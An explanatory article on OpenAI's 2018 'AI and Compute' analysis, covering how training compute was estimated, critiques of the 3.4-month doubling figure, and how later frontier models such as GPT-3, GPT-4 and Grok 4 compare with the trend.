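# OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" analysis and how industry and governments used it

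## What did OpenAI publish in 2018, and why?

On 16 May 2018, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI published *AI and Compute* on its website, a short analysis of how much computation goes into building artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the computation used to train fifteen well-known systems. They found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, a total rise of more than 300,000-fold. For decades, computer hardware had improved at a rate closer to one doubling every two years. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Hernandez also went to work there.

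### Compute and how to count it

Most modern AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input, such as a photograph, to produce an output, such as the word "dog". Training means finding good values for the parameters. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of examples. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in that process.

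The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, so it measures a chip's speed rather than the size of a job. Training runs involve so many operations that Amodei and Hernandez used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a length of time.

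A quantity that doubles every T months grows exponentially, by a factor of 2^(t/T) after t months. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, a year holds about three and a half doublings, or growth by a factor of between 11 and 12, which "AI and Compute" rounded to ten. A 300,000-fold rise takes about eighteen doublings, or a little over five years at that pace.

"AI and Compute" compared the growth in training compute with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the term more loosely for the falling price of computation, as Hernandez has. OpenAI calculated that training compute would have grown only sevenfold since 2012 if it had doubled every two years.

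OpenAI later revised its text, so these numbers differ slightly from the ones it first published, and both versions are in circulation. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quoted the original opening paragraph, which had a doubling time of 3.5 months and, for comparison, an 18-month doubling period for Moore's law, which would have produced a twelvefold rise. The day after OpenAI published the analysis, the trade outlet Synced used the earlier figure in the headline of *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018).

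### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The post centers on a single chart, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which plots compute in petaflop/s-days against date. The vertical scale is logarithmic, meaning each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Amodei and Hernandez picked systems that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. They aimed for each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three.

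The trend began with AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a congressional subcommittee that the 2012 system could identify the objects in a picture about 85 percent of the time, an unprecedented result on a widely studied test. One of its creators, Ilya Sutskever, went on to co-found OpenAI. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hernandez described the machine as more or less somebody's souped-up gaming computer. Training used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of compute, which a machine sustaining one petaflop per second would have completed in about eight minutes.

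AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's sister company DeepMind, is near the other end. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. The same hypothetical machine would need almost five years to perform 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Systems for recognizing speech, translating languages and classifying images fall between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, as does an OpenAI program that played the video game Dota.

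OpenAI divided the history into four periods by how many chips researchers could use to train one system. Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016, large ones used 10 to 100. Researchers usually split the work by giving each chip a different portion of the training examples, but at that scale, adding more chips brought less and less benefit.

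In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways around this limit. Some trained with far larger batches of examples at each step. Others used architecture search, in which a computer trains many candidate networks to find a good design. One such project in the dataset trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. AlphaGo Zero's self-play could also be spread across many chips, because the program generated its own training material. Specialized processors, such as Google's tensor processing units, and faster connections between chips raised the limit further.

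Better chips therefore explain only a small part of the rise. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. In a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?*, Hernandez roughly estimated that between 2012 and 2018 higher spending contributed a factor of about 40,000 and cheaper computation a factor of about eight, which multiply to roughly 300,000. This matters for extrapolating the trend because laboratories and their funders choose how much to spend, and could speed up or stop their spending depending partly on what they expected of AI.

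### What the authors concluded

Amodei and Hernandez named three things that drive progress in AI: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They focused on compute largely because they could measure it. Better algorithms have no natural unit, and data comes in too many forms to add up easily, but anyone with enough detail about a training run can estimate how many operations it used. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data center, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best systems were.

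OpenAI was fairly guarded about the benefits of compute. It wrote that within many existing areas of AI, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance and often complemented improvements in algorithms, but that heavy computation sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of current methods. An appendix listed six important results that had needed very little compute. One was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design that later language models adopted. OpenAI estimated that this result took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about fifteen times as much as AlexNet and about 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero.

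"AI and Compute" gave several reasons to think the growth could continue. Many start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and some promised large gains in operations per watt within a year or two. Researchers could also combine the new methods of spreading work across chips, which would multiply the gains from each.

The rest of the case was economic. They believed the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Most neural-network computation went into inference, or running finished systems for users, and companies that already owned chips for inference could use some of them for training. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that Google had worked out that it would have to double its data centers just to run the speech models if voice queries reached a substantial share of its searches, perhaps a fifth. A company facing that expense has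 good reason to spend heavily on training a better model.

"AI and Compute" acknowledged that cost would eventually limit how many chips anyone could use together, and that physics would limit how efficient each chip could become. Amodei and Hernandez considered the outer limit on spending distant, since the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. But if the cost of the largest training run rose tenfold every year, it would go from a few million dollars to a trillion in five or six years. They spoke only of "several more years" of growth, if the economic incentive was strong enough. They wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would not continue in the short term, but that past trends could not show how long it would last.

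### Why OpenAI published it

OpenAI's stated purpose was to encourage people to prepare for more capable AI. "AI and Compute" advised in its opening paragraph that, as long as the trend held, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid improvement made it critical to start work at once on safety and on malicious uses of AI. OpenAI wanted policymakers and developers to get ahead of such trends instead of reacting late.

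The 2018 text made only this general appeal for foresight to policymakers and proposed no law, budget or limit on compute. OpenAI added the one concrete recommendation now on the page, that governments consider more funding for academic AI research, in a November 2019 addendum. The original ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI in machine learning, policy and infrastructure.

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018, though it set up a profit-capped company the following year. In its 2018 tax filing, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the charter it published in spring 2018, OpenAI committed to making artificial general intelligence safe and spreading its benefits widely. It defined the term as highly autonomous systems that outperform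 people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that safety and policy advocacy alone would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities itself. Work at the cutting edge was already expensive, with OpenAI spending roughly $30 million on computing in 2017, as Quartz (2026) reported.

OpenAI was already calling for better measurement of AI before it published "AI and Compute". Four weeks earlier, Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, had testified to a congressional subcommittee, mainly about ethical norms, the AI workforce and the need to measure progress in AI. He said that companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret and that hardly anyone knew how widely governments and businesses had deployed AI. He wanted public money for long-term measurement of AI, perhaps with one federal agency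 in the lead. Amodei and Hernandez thanked Clark for help with "AI and Compute", which was a small example of the kind of measurement he had asked the government to do.

Hernandez gave the fullest account of the motives two years later. He told Koehler and colleagues that people arguing about AI tended to talk past each other. Some called it the most important technology in the world because of what it might do later, while others distrusted speculation and would discuss only what AI could already do. Outsiders had little means of judging between them. In Hernandez's view, a measured trend gave both camps evidence to discuss, and most people would accept forecasts that extended the trend while considering what might change it. He himself found the pooled judgment of skilled forecasters compelling, but knew that most people weren't looking for that.

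He had come to the subject through forecasting rather than AI research. While working as a data scientist at Twitch, a video game streaming site, he read *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, and began asking colleagues to put probabilities on their plans. He also built an exercise in which staff guessed past company figures and saw the answers immediately, which taught them how far to trust their own confidence. Similar work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, led him to forecasts about AI. He moved to OpenAI, which had not advertised a post, because forecasters need experts' time and a leading laboratory was the best place to get it. His first project there was "AI and Compute", with Amodei.

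OpenAI also deliberately chose to publish the analysis as a blog post. Hernandez said the intended readers were more or less every decision-maker in the world, from politicians and chief executives to other researchers, who often prefer to read a post before deciding whether to open a paper. OpenAI's staff could then present the result in person to the people they most wanted to reach, as co-founder Greg Brockman did before Congress in June 2018 (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). Hernandez also hoped that officials would start to track such trends themselves.

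He was cautious about drawing conclusions from the number. He called AI progress one of the "fuzzier things" he had tried to measure, because it had no measures as clear as a company's revenue and costs. The compute trend had modestly raised his estimate of how fast AI would progress, but he did not think it settled whether compute mattered more than algorithms or data. If compute had been driving progress, he thought progress might well slow down when the growth in compute stopped. He found practical lessons easier to draw, and they varied with the reader. He said governments should give academics large amounts of compute, since university researchers were falling behind industrial laboratories and could no longer check the laboratories' results. The head of a chip company such as Nvidia could show the graph to investors as evidence of demand.

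## How was the 3.4-month figure calculated, and how sound is it?

The 3.4-month figure comes from the slope of a straight line that Amodei and Hernandez fitted to fifteen points on a logarithmic chart. They calculated the points from details in published papers and usually checked the results with the researchers who had built the systems. The individual estimates are fairly sound, but the choice of systems is weaker because a few unusual ones strongly affect the slope.

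### Two ways to estimate training compute

OpenAI preferred to count the arithmetic directly. A network's design fixes how many multiplications and additions the computer needs to turn one example into an output, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. OpenAI assumed that the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so each training example costs three forward passes in all. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who later repeated the analysis with many more systems, argue in their own guide to such estimates that the ratio is often close to two to one. The formula is:

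training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

The 2 appears because OpenAI counted a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as separate operations. An epoch is one pass through the whole set of training examples. AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per photograph, and its creators trained it on 1.2 million photographs for 90 epochs:

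0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so this comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gave 0.0054, presumably because it started from less rounded inputs.

Some papers do not describe the network in enough detail for this. In those cases OpenAI started from the hardware and multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of training and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It usually assumed 33 percent for GPUs and 17 percent for ordinary processors, from its own experience. AlexNet's two GPUs had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflops each and ran for five to six days:

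2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounded this to 0.0058. Utilization is the least certain number in the calculation. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for everything else, but said they were unsure what was best. Using 40 percent for AlexNet would raise the estimate by about a fifth.

OpenAI applied both methods whenever it could, and published the results for five systems:

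| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognizing images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Recognizing images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Recognizing speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The two methods' estimates differ by at most about 40 percent. This is good evidence that they are roughly right, since one method relies on the network's design and the other on the hardware. The methods agree less closely on Seq2Seq than they appear to, because the inputs OpenAI printed for the first method multiply to about 0.13 rather than 0.085. The difference is still well within the factor of two or three OpenAI was aiming for.

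Figures from different publications are harder to compare because researchers count operations differently. OpenAI's later analysis, *AI and efficiency*, gives AlexNet's training compute as 0.0031 petaflop/s-days, little more than half the 2018 figure. One likely reason is that the two analyses counted multiply-adds differently. Some measuring tools count a multiply-add as one operation rather than two because chips usually carry it out as a single instruction, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends and continues the work of Sevilla and colleagues. Either convention gives the same growth rate if it is used for every system in the dataset.

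### From fifteen estimates to a doubling time

The dataset's endpoints are enough to reproduce the 3.4-month figure. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. The dataset runs from AlexNet, at the end of September 2012, to AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, in early December 2017. That is about 62 months, or 3.4 months per doubling. Ending instead with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, gives 3.3 months. OpenAI took its own figure from the line of best fit through all fifteen points, so the endpoint calculation is only a check.

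Doubling every two years would have produced growth of 2^(62/24), or about sixfold, over the same 62 months. OpenAI's figure of sevenfold corresponds to about 67 months, the time from AlexNet to the publication of "AI and Compute".

OpenAI's correction of the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months was small, but the difference compounds. Over 62 months, a 3.5-month doubling time produces growth of about 215,000-fold and a 3.4-month doubling time about 310,000-fold, so the corrected figure fits the claimed 300,000-fold rise better. The revision of the Moore's law comparison mattered more. OpenAI replaced the twelvefold rise in the original text, which AI Impacts preserved, with a sevenfold one. This widened the gap between AI training and ordinary hardware progress from a factor of about 25,000 to about 43,000, although the AI data had not changed.

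### The years before 2012

In November 2019, OpenAI added about ten older systems to the analysis, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network that it dated to 1959. The additions included TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon, and LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits. Where possible, OpenAI's researchers rebuilt the old models in software and counted the operations. Many of the papers had few details about the computers used, so OpenAI aimed only to estimate compute to the right order of magnitude.

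OpenAI's analysis found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Over those 53 years, compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. At the post-2012 pace, the same growth would take seven and a half years. The two-year figure is not very sensitive to errors in the crude compute estimates because the period is so long. If the estimate at one end were off by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between about 21 and 27 months.

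OpenAI also concluded in the addendum that "AI winters", the periods when enthusiasm and funding dried up, had little effect on the compute that researchers used for training. This conclusion applies only to systems that learn from data, because OpenAI left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had attracted substantial investment in those decades.

The addendum strengthened the claim that something changed around 2012. But it used the same fifteen systems as before for the period after 2012, so it added no evidence about how fast training compute grew in that period.

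### Errors in the individual estimates

Threefold errors in OpenAI's compute estimates would change the doubling time only slightly, because the estimated rise is 300,000-fold. If OpenAI overestimated AlphaGo Zero's compute by a factor of three and underestimated AlexNet's by the same factor, the true rise would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months. If both errors went the other way, it would be 2.9 months.

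Some of the estimates are probably less accurate than that. Epoch AI grades the accuracy of its own estimates, and Our World in Data's *AI training computation* explains the grades. "Confident" means a 90 percent probability that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true value. Epoch AI gives this grade only when a reliable source provides specific technical details. "Likely" means within a factor of ten, and "speculative" means within a factor of 31.

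OpenAI's estimate for Google's Neural Machine Translation system, from September 2016, was looser. The published training run used 96 GPUs for nine days, or about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Google's production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. That adjustment alone could make the estimate wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

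### The choice of systems

The opening sentence of "AI and Compute" refers to the largest AI training runs, but several systems on the chart were much smaller than the largest of their time. DQN, a DeepMind program from December 2013 that learned to play Atari games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 as much as AlexNet had used over a year earlier. A very low point near the start of the period makes the fitted line steeper.

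OpenAI also left out some larger runs from the early years. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* lists a July 2012 network that learned visual features from unlabeled images and used slightly more compute than AlexNet. It also lists a December 2014 language model that used 3 × 10^20 operations, over ten times as much as Deep Speech 2 a year later, and a 2007 language model that used about three times as much compute as AlexNet. Measured from the 2007 model to AlphaGo Zero, training compute doubled about every 7.4 months. OpenAI had reason to leave that model out, since it was a statistical model of word sequences and not a neural network. But AlexNet started a new kind of AI system without setting a record for computation, so a trend that begins with it partly measures how quickly researchers scaled neural networks up to use hardware that large companies already had.

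Some critics doubted that the chart measured progress. Jeremy Howard, a former president and chief scientist of the data-science site Kaggle, thought that technologists simply use the biggest machines they can get, and that the chart showed only the growing resources available to researchers, according to comments collected by Synced. His objection is to how the chart was interpreted, so the 3.4-month figure could be exactly right even if he was correct. Compute is also an inconsistent measure of capability over time because algorithms improve. OpenAI later found that by 2019, training a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012.

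### The weight of the two Go programs

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the highest points on the chart. They are two of the four systems for which OpenAI published no worked calculation; the others are the image classifier GoogLeNet and OpenAI's own Dota program. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero omitted the number of machines that played the training games, so a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, inferred it from the number of games and an average length of 211 moves. For the smaller of two training runs, the post estimated 1,595 machines with a total of 6,380 of Google's specialized processors.

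The 300,000-fold comparison between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero also depends on what counts as training compute. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to the games it played against itself, which supplied its training data. Choosing a single move takes hundreds of forward passes, so the games used far more compute than the adjustments to the network. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had taken and labeled, and its total does not include that work.

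Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* reports that AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, each used more than 10^23 operations, over ten times as many as any earlier system. That agrees with OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which works out to about 1.5 × 10^23. The table in *Training cluster size* lists only 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero, about 230 times less than OpenAI's estimate. Leaving out the self-play games could explain the gap, although Epoch AI may have had another reason. With the lower figure, the largest system on OpenAI's chart would be Google's translation system, at about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute.

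Neural Architecture Search raises a similar problem because its 22 petaflop/s-days cover all 12,800 candidate networks, whereas AlexNet's total covers one training run and excludes any trial runs its creators made while designing it by hand. The search only loosely fits OpenAI's stated measure, which was the compute used to train a single model.

Refitting the line shows how much the doubling time depends on the Go programs. The fits below use OpenAI's published compute estimates for eleven systems, Epoch AI's for GoogLeNet and the Dota program, and the date each system's creators published it. Unless otherwise noted, the fits set AlphaGo Zero's compute at 300,000 times AlexNet's.

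| Systems in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All fifteen, as OpenAI published it | 3.4 months |
| Without AlphaZero | 3.5 months |
| Without AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero | 3.9 months |
| Without any of the four game-playing programs | 4.1 months |
| All fifteen, with Epoch AI's low figures for the two Go programs | 4.4 months |

Removing the two Go programs lowers growth from 11.5-fold to about 8.5-fold a year, still far faster than Moore's law. But the thirteen remaining points scatter widely around their trend line, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from about 2.7 to 6.8 months. So few systems give little support for a figure as precise as 3.4 months.

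Training compute was also growing fast before the Go programs appeared. It rose by a factor of about 14,000 in the four years between AlexNet and Google's translation system, doubling every 3.5 months. The adjustment for the production version is uncertain, but it only widens the estimate to between 3.1 and 4.0 months.

*Training compute of frontier AI models* (Epoch AI, 2024) excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its preferred trend for the largest systems. Epoch AI considers them untypical of modern machine learning and found that these two systems alone distort the trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower after it. OpenAI drew its trend line when they were the latest large systems, which is when including them could steepen the line most.

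### A larger dataset

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough check of the figure. It covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable in at least one way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Systems from 2020 onward had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgment to decide which were notable.

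They used OpenAI's two estimation methods and counted only the final training run. They discarded a few systems with unusually low compute for their time, most of them in new areas such as poker. To get confidence intervals, they refitted the trend 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

Their doubling time for 1952 to 2010 was 21.3 months, close to the two years in OpenAI's addendum. For the years after AlexNet they found slower growth than OpenAI had, with a doubling time of 5.7 months between September 2012 and February 2022. When they restricted the data to OpenAI's period, most of the difference disappeared:

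| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 |
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2–7.8 |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1–3.5 |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9–6.8 |

The 3.7-month figure in the first row is the best independent support for OpenAI's figure, because it is based on twice as many systems, chosen by a more explicit rule. It is only partly independent, because its dataset also includes the Go programs and draws on earlier collections.

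Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the slower growth over the whole decade. One is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The other, which they preferred, is that a separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, starting with the first AlphaGo, when big companies began to spend far more on a few flagship projects. These systems used about a hundred times as much compute as ordinary ones. On this view, OpenAI fitted one line through both groups and so treated the jump between them as steady growth, because its early points were all ordinary systems and its last ones included very large ones.

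Their own fits show a sign of such a jump. The line for 2012 to 2017 ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line for the following years starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This drop is what one would expect if a few exceptional systems had pulled up the end of the first line, and a smooth slowdown would not produce it. The regular-scale systems, taken alone, grew at about the same rate before and after the end of 2017.

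The evidence for two groups is inconclusive. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff that matched their selection. Moving the cutoff barely changed the growth rates, but they said they were not confident in the distinction and the data allowed other interpretations. They also warned against fitting trends to record-setting systems alone, because outliers tend to dominate such trends. The compute used by their record-setting systems from 2009 to 2016 doubled every 7.2 months, but that estimate is based on only seven systems and has an uncertainty interval of about 3 to 12 months.

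They also looked at each field separately. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled about every 6.0 months for vision systems and every 4.8 months for language systems. They found no consistent trend for games. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that it did not rule out a decline in compute. OpenAI's dataset depended heavily on games, which supplied its lowest point, DQN, and its two highest.

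## Did training compute keep growing that fast?

Training compute kept growing exponentially after OpenAI published "AI and Compute", but it did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. The record for training compute barely moved between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Since then, the compute used to train the largest language models has doubled roughly every five to six months, which is still at least four times as fast as Moore's law.

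People often conflate these two claims when they say that the trend "continued" or "ended". The difference between the rates compounds quickly. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months produces about 200,000-fold growth, while doubling every 5.2 months produces about 3,000-fold growth.

### Early forecasts of the end

Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* when the largest training run would become unaffordable. The estimate starts from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including the experiments before the final run. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices for its chips, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that.

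The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one run, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend up to $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Companies would then be unable to keep up with the trend after 3.5 to 4.5 years, in 2022 or early 2023, and the government a year or so later. If specialized chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three or four years, which gave an outer limit of about ten years.

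Carey's formula for combining the two rates is slightly off. Correctly subtracting the fall in prices from the growth in compute gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.3 years and brings the end dates forward by three to six months. The conclusion still holds, and Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told Congress that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey's dates left little room for that forecast, which Carey called a bold prediction.

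A few months later, Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) questioned what the trend implied about progress. OpenAI had offered its data as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel argued that, if compute drove progress, the same data could also be a reason to expect a slowdown fairly soon. If the improvement already seen since 2012 had taken far more compute than people realized, then each unit of compute had contributed less than they thought. Growth that fast would also be closer to its financial limits.

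Garfinkel thought this was close to the default reading, because researchers in other fields usually treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs each year has stayed steady. One reply is that AI might become broadly capable once training compute passes some threshold, perhaps one related to the human brain, so faster growth would make this happen sooner. Garfinkel accepted the logic but thought it would be very hard to show where the threshold was, that compute would reach it before the money ran out, and that reaching it would be nearly enough to make AI broadly capable.

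Garfinkel was right that the pace could not last. Growth in compute has fallen from about 3.5 doublings a year to 2.3, but the expected slowdown in AI progress has not followed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. New methods can evidently make up for slower growth in compute, which an argument about compute alone leaves out.

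### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

GPT-3 was the first clear test of the trend. OpenAI estimated AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days and GPT-3's at 3,640. The two systems appeared 31 months apart, long enough for 9.1 doublings at the old pace:

2^(31/3.4) ≈ 550-fold expected growth

3,640 / 1,860 ≈ 2-fold actual growth

The record for training compute took about 32 months to double. If the trend had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have used about a million petaflop/s-days by then.

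For a while, one uncertain estimate made the slowdown hard to see. In January 2019 DeepMind announced AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, and an early calculation put its training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly on the trend. It assumed that some 600 versions of the program had all trained for the full two weeks, but most of them were probably frozen copies that served only as opponents. DeepMind's later paper gave firmer details of a larger version, in which 12 agents trained on 32 chips each for 44 days. That works out to about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than half of AlphaGo Zero's total. By early 2021 critics were pointing out that the record for training compute had doubled less than once in three years, after about ten doublings in the three years before 2018. They concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it.

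The pause came partly because the record for training compute passed from a game-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, to language models. Epoch AI found that language models took two years to reach AlphaGo Zero's scale. Their compute was rising quickly, but from a much lower starting point. Cost alone does not explain the pause, since companies with research budgets in the billions had hardly increased their spending on the largest run. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's final run at around $3 million, and a realistic estimate for GPT-3's is about $4.6 million.

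### The year the old trend would have consumed US GDP

In January 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a report also titled *AI and Compute*, in which Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what it would cost to stay on the old trend. They deliberately started with a low price to avoid exaggerating future costs. Renting Google's specialized chips came to about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at full speed, and at that price GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train.

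They then extended the 3.4-month trend. It called for a model of just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. From there the projected cost of a single training run passed several famous projects in quick succession:

| Benchmark | Cost | Date the trend would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
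| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo program, one year at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | the whole economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would barely have extended the trend. Training a model on the trend would cost as much as US GDP in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chip supply would also have limited growth. Lohn and Musser estimated that by December 2025 a model on the trend would need every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. If they had underestimated the number of chips by a factor of ten, that point would come only one year later.

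In June 2026, the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year in capital spending on AI chips and data centers, or about 3 percent of US GDP, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Any single training run accounted for a small fraction of that.

Lohn and Musser thought the slowdown had probably begun, since GPT-3 fell below their trend line. But their line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3, only 5.5 times GPT-3's actual compute. Counting forward from AlphaGo Zero instead gives a shortfall of nearly 300-fold, because AlphaGo Zero was about 50 times above their line. The smaller shortfall is the fairer test of OpenAI's trend, while the larger one shows how much growth in the record for training compute had slowed.

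They also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3. This overstates the growth, since compute rose about 600,000-fold between those systems, or one doubling every 4.8 months.

They concluded more broadly that further progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms, better hardware and more specialized applications, because compute could not keep growing as it had. They were right that the old rate could not last, but they underestimated how much compute would still contribute. Developers soon resumed scaling up, more slowly than doubling every 3.4 months but still very fast.

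### GPT-4 and Grok 4

OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of AI scaling, uses an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations on some 24,000 Nvidia chips. The largest run with a credible public estimate is that of Grok 4, a July 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Both can be compared with AlphaGo Zero in the same way as GPT-3:

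| System | Date | Growth since AlphaGo Zero | Growth if compute had doubled every 3.4 months | Average doubling time since AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2-fold | 550-fold | 32 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 120-fold | 570,000-fold | 9.3 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3,100-fold | 170-million-fold | 8.0 months |

Projecting from AlphaGo Zero sets a high bar, but the gap also widens against Lohn and Musser's lower trend line. GPT-3's training compute fell below that line by a factor of 5.5, GPT-4's by about 90 and Grok 4's by about 1,000. On that line, a training run in July 2025 would have used some six billion petaflop/s-days. By the end of 2025, developers worldwide had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If each had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 30 percent utilization, together they would have needed nearly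 three years to complete that run.

The pause before 2020 accounts for much of the shortfall. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold in 62 months, doubling every 5.8 months. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would be between 5.1 and 6.9 months. Over the nearly thirteen years from AlexNet to Grok 4, compute grew about a billionfold, doubling every 5.1 months on average.

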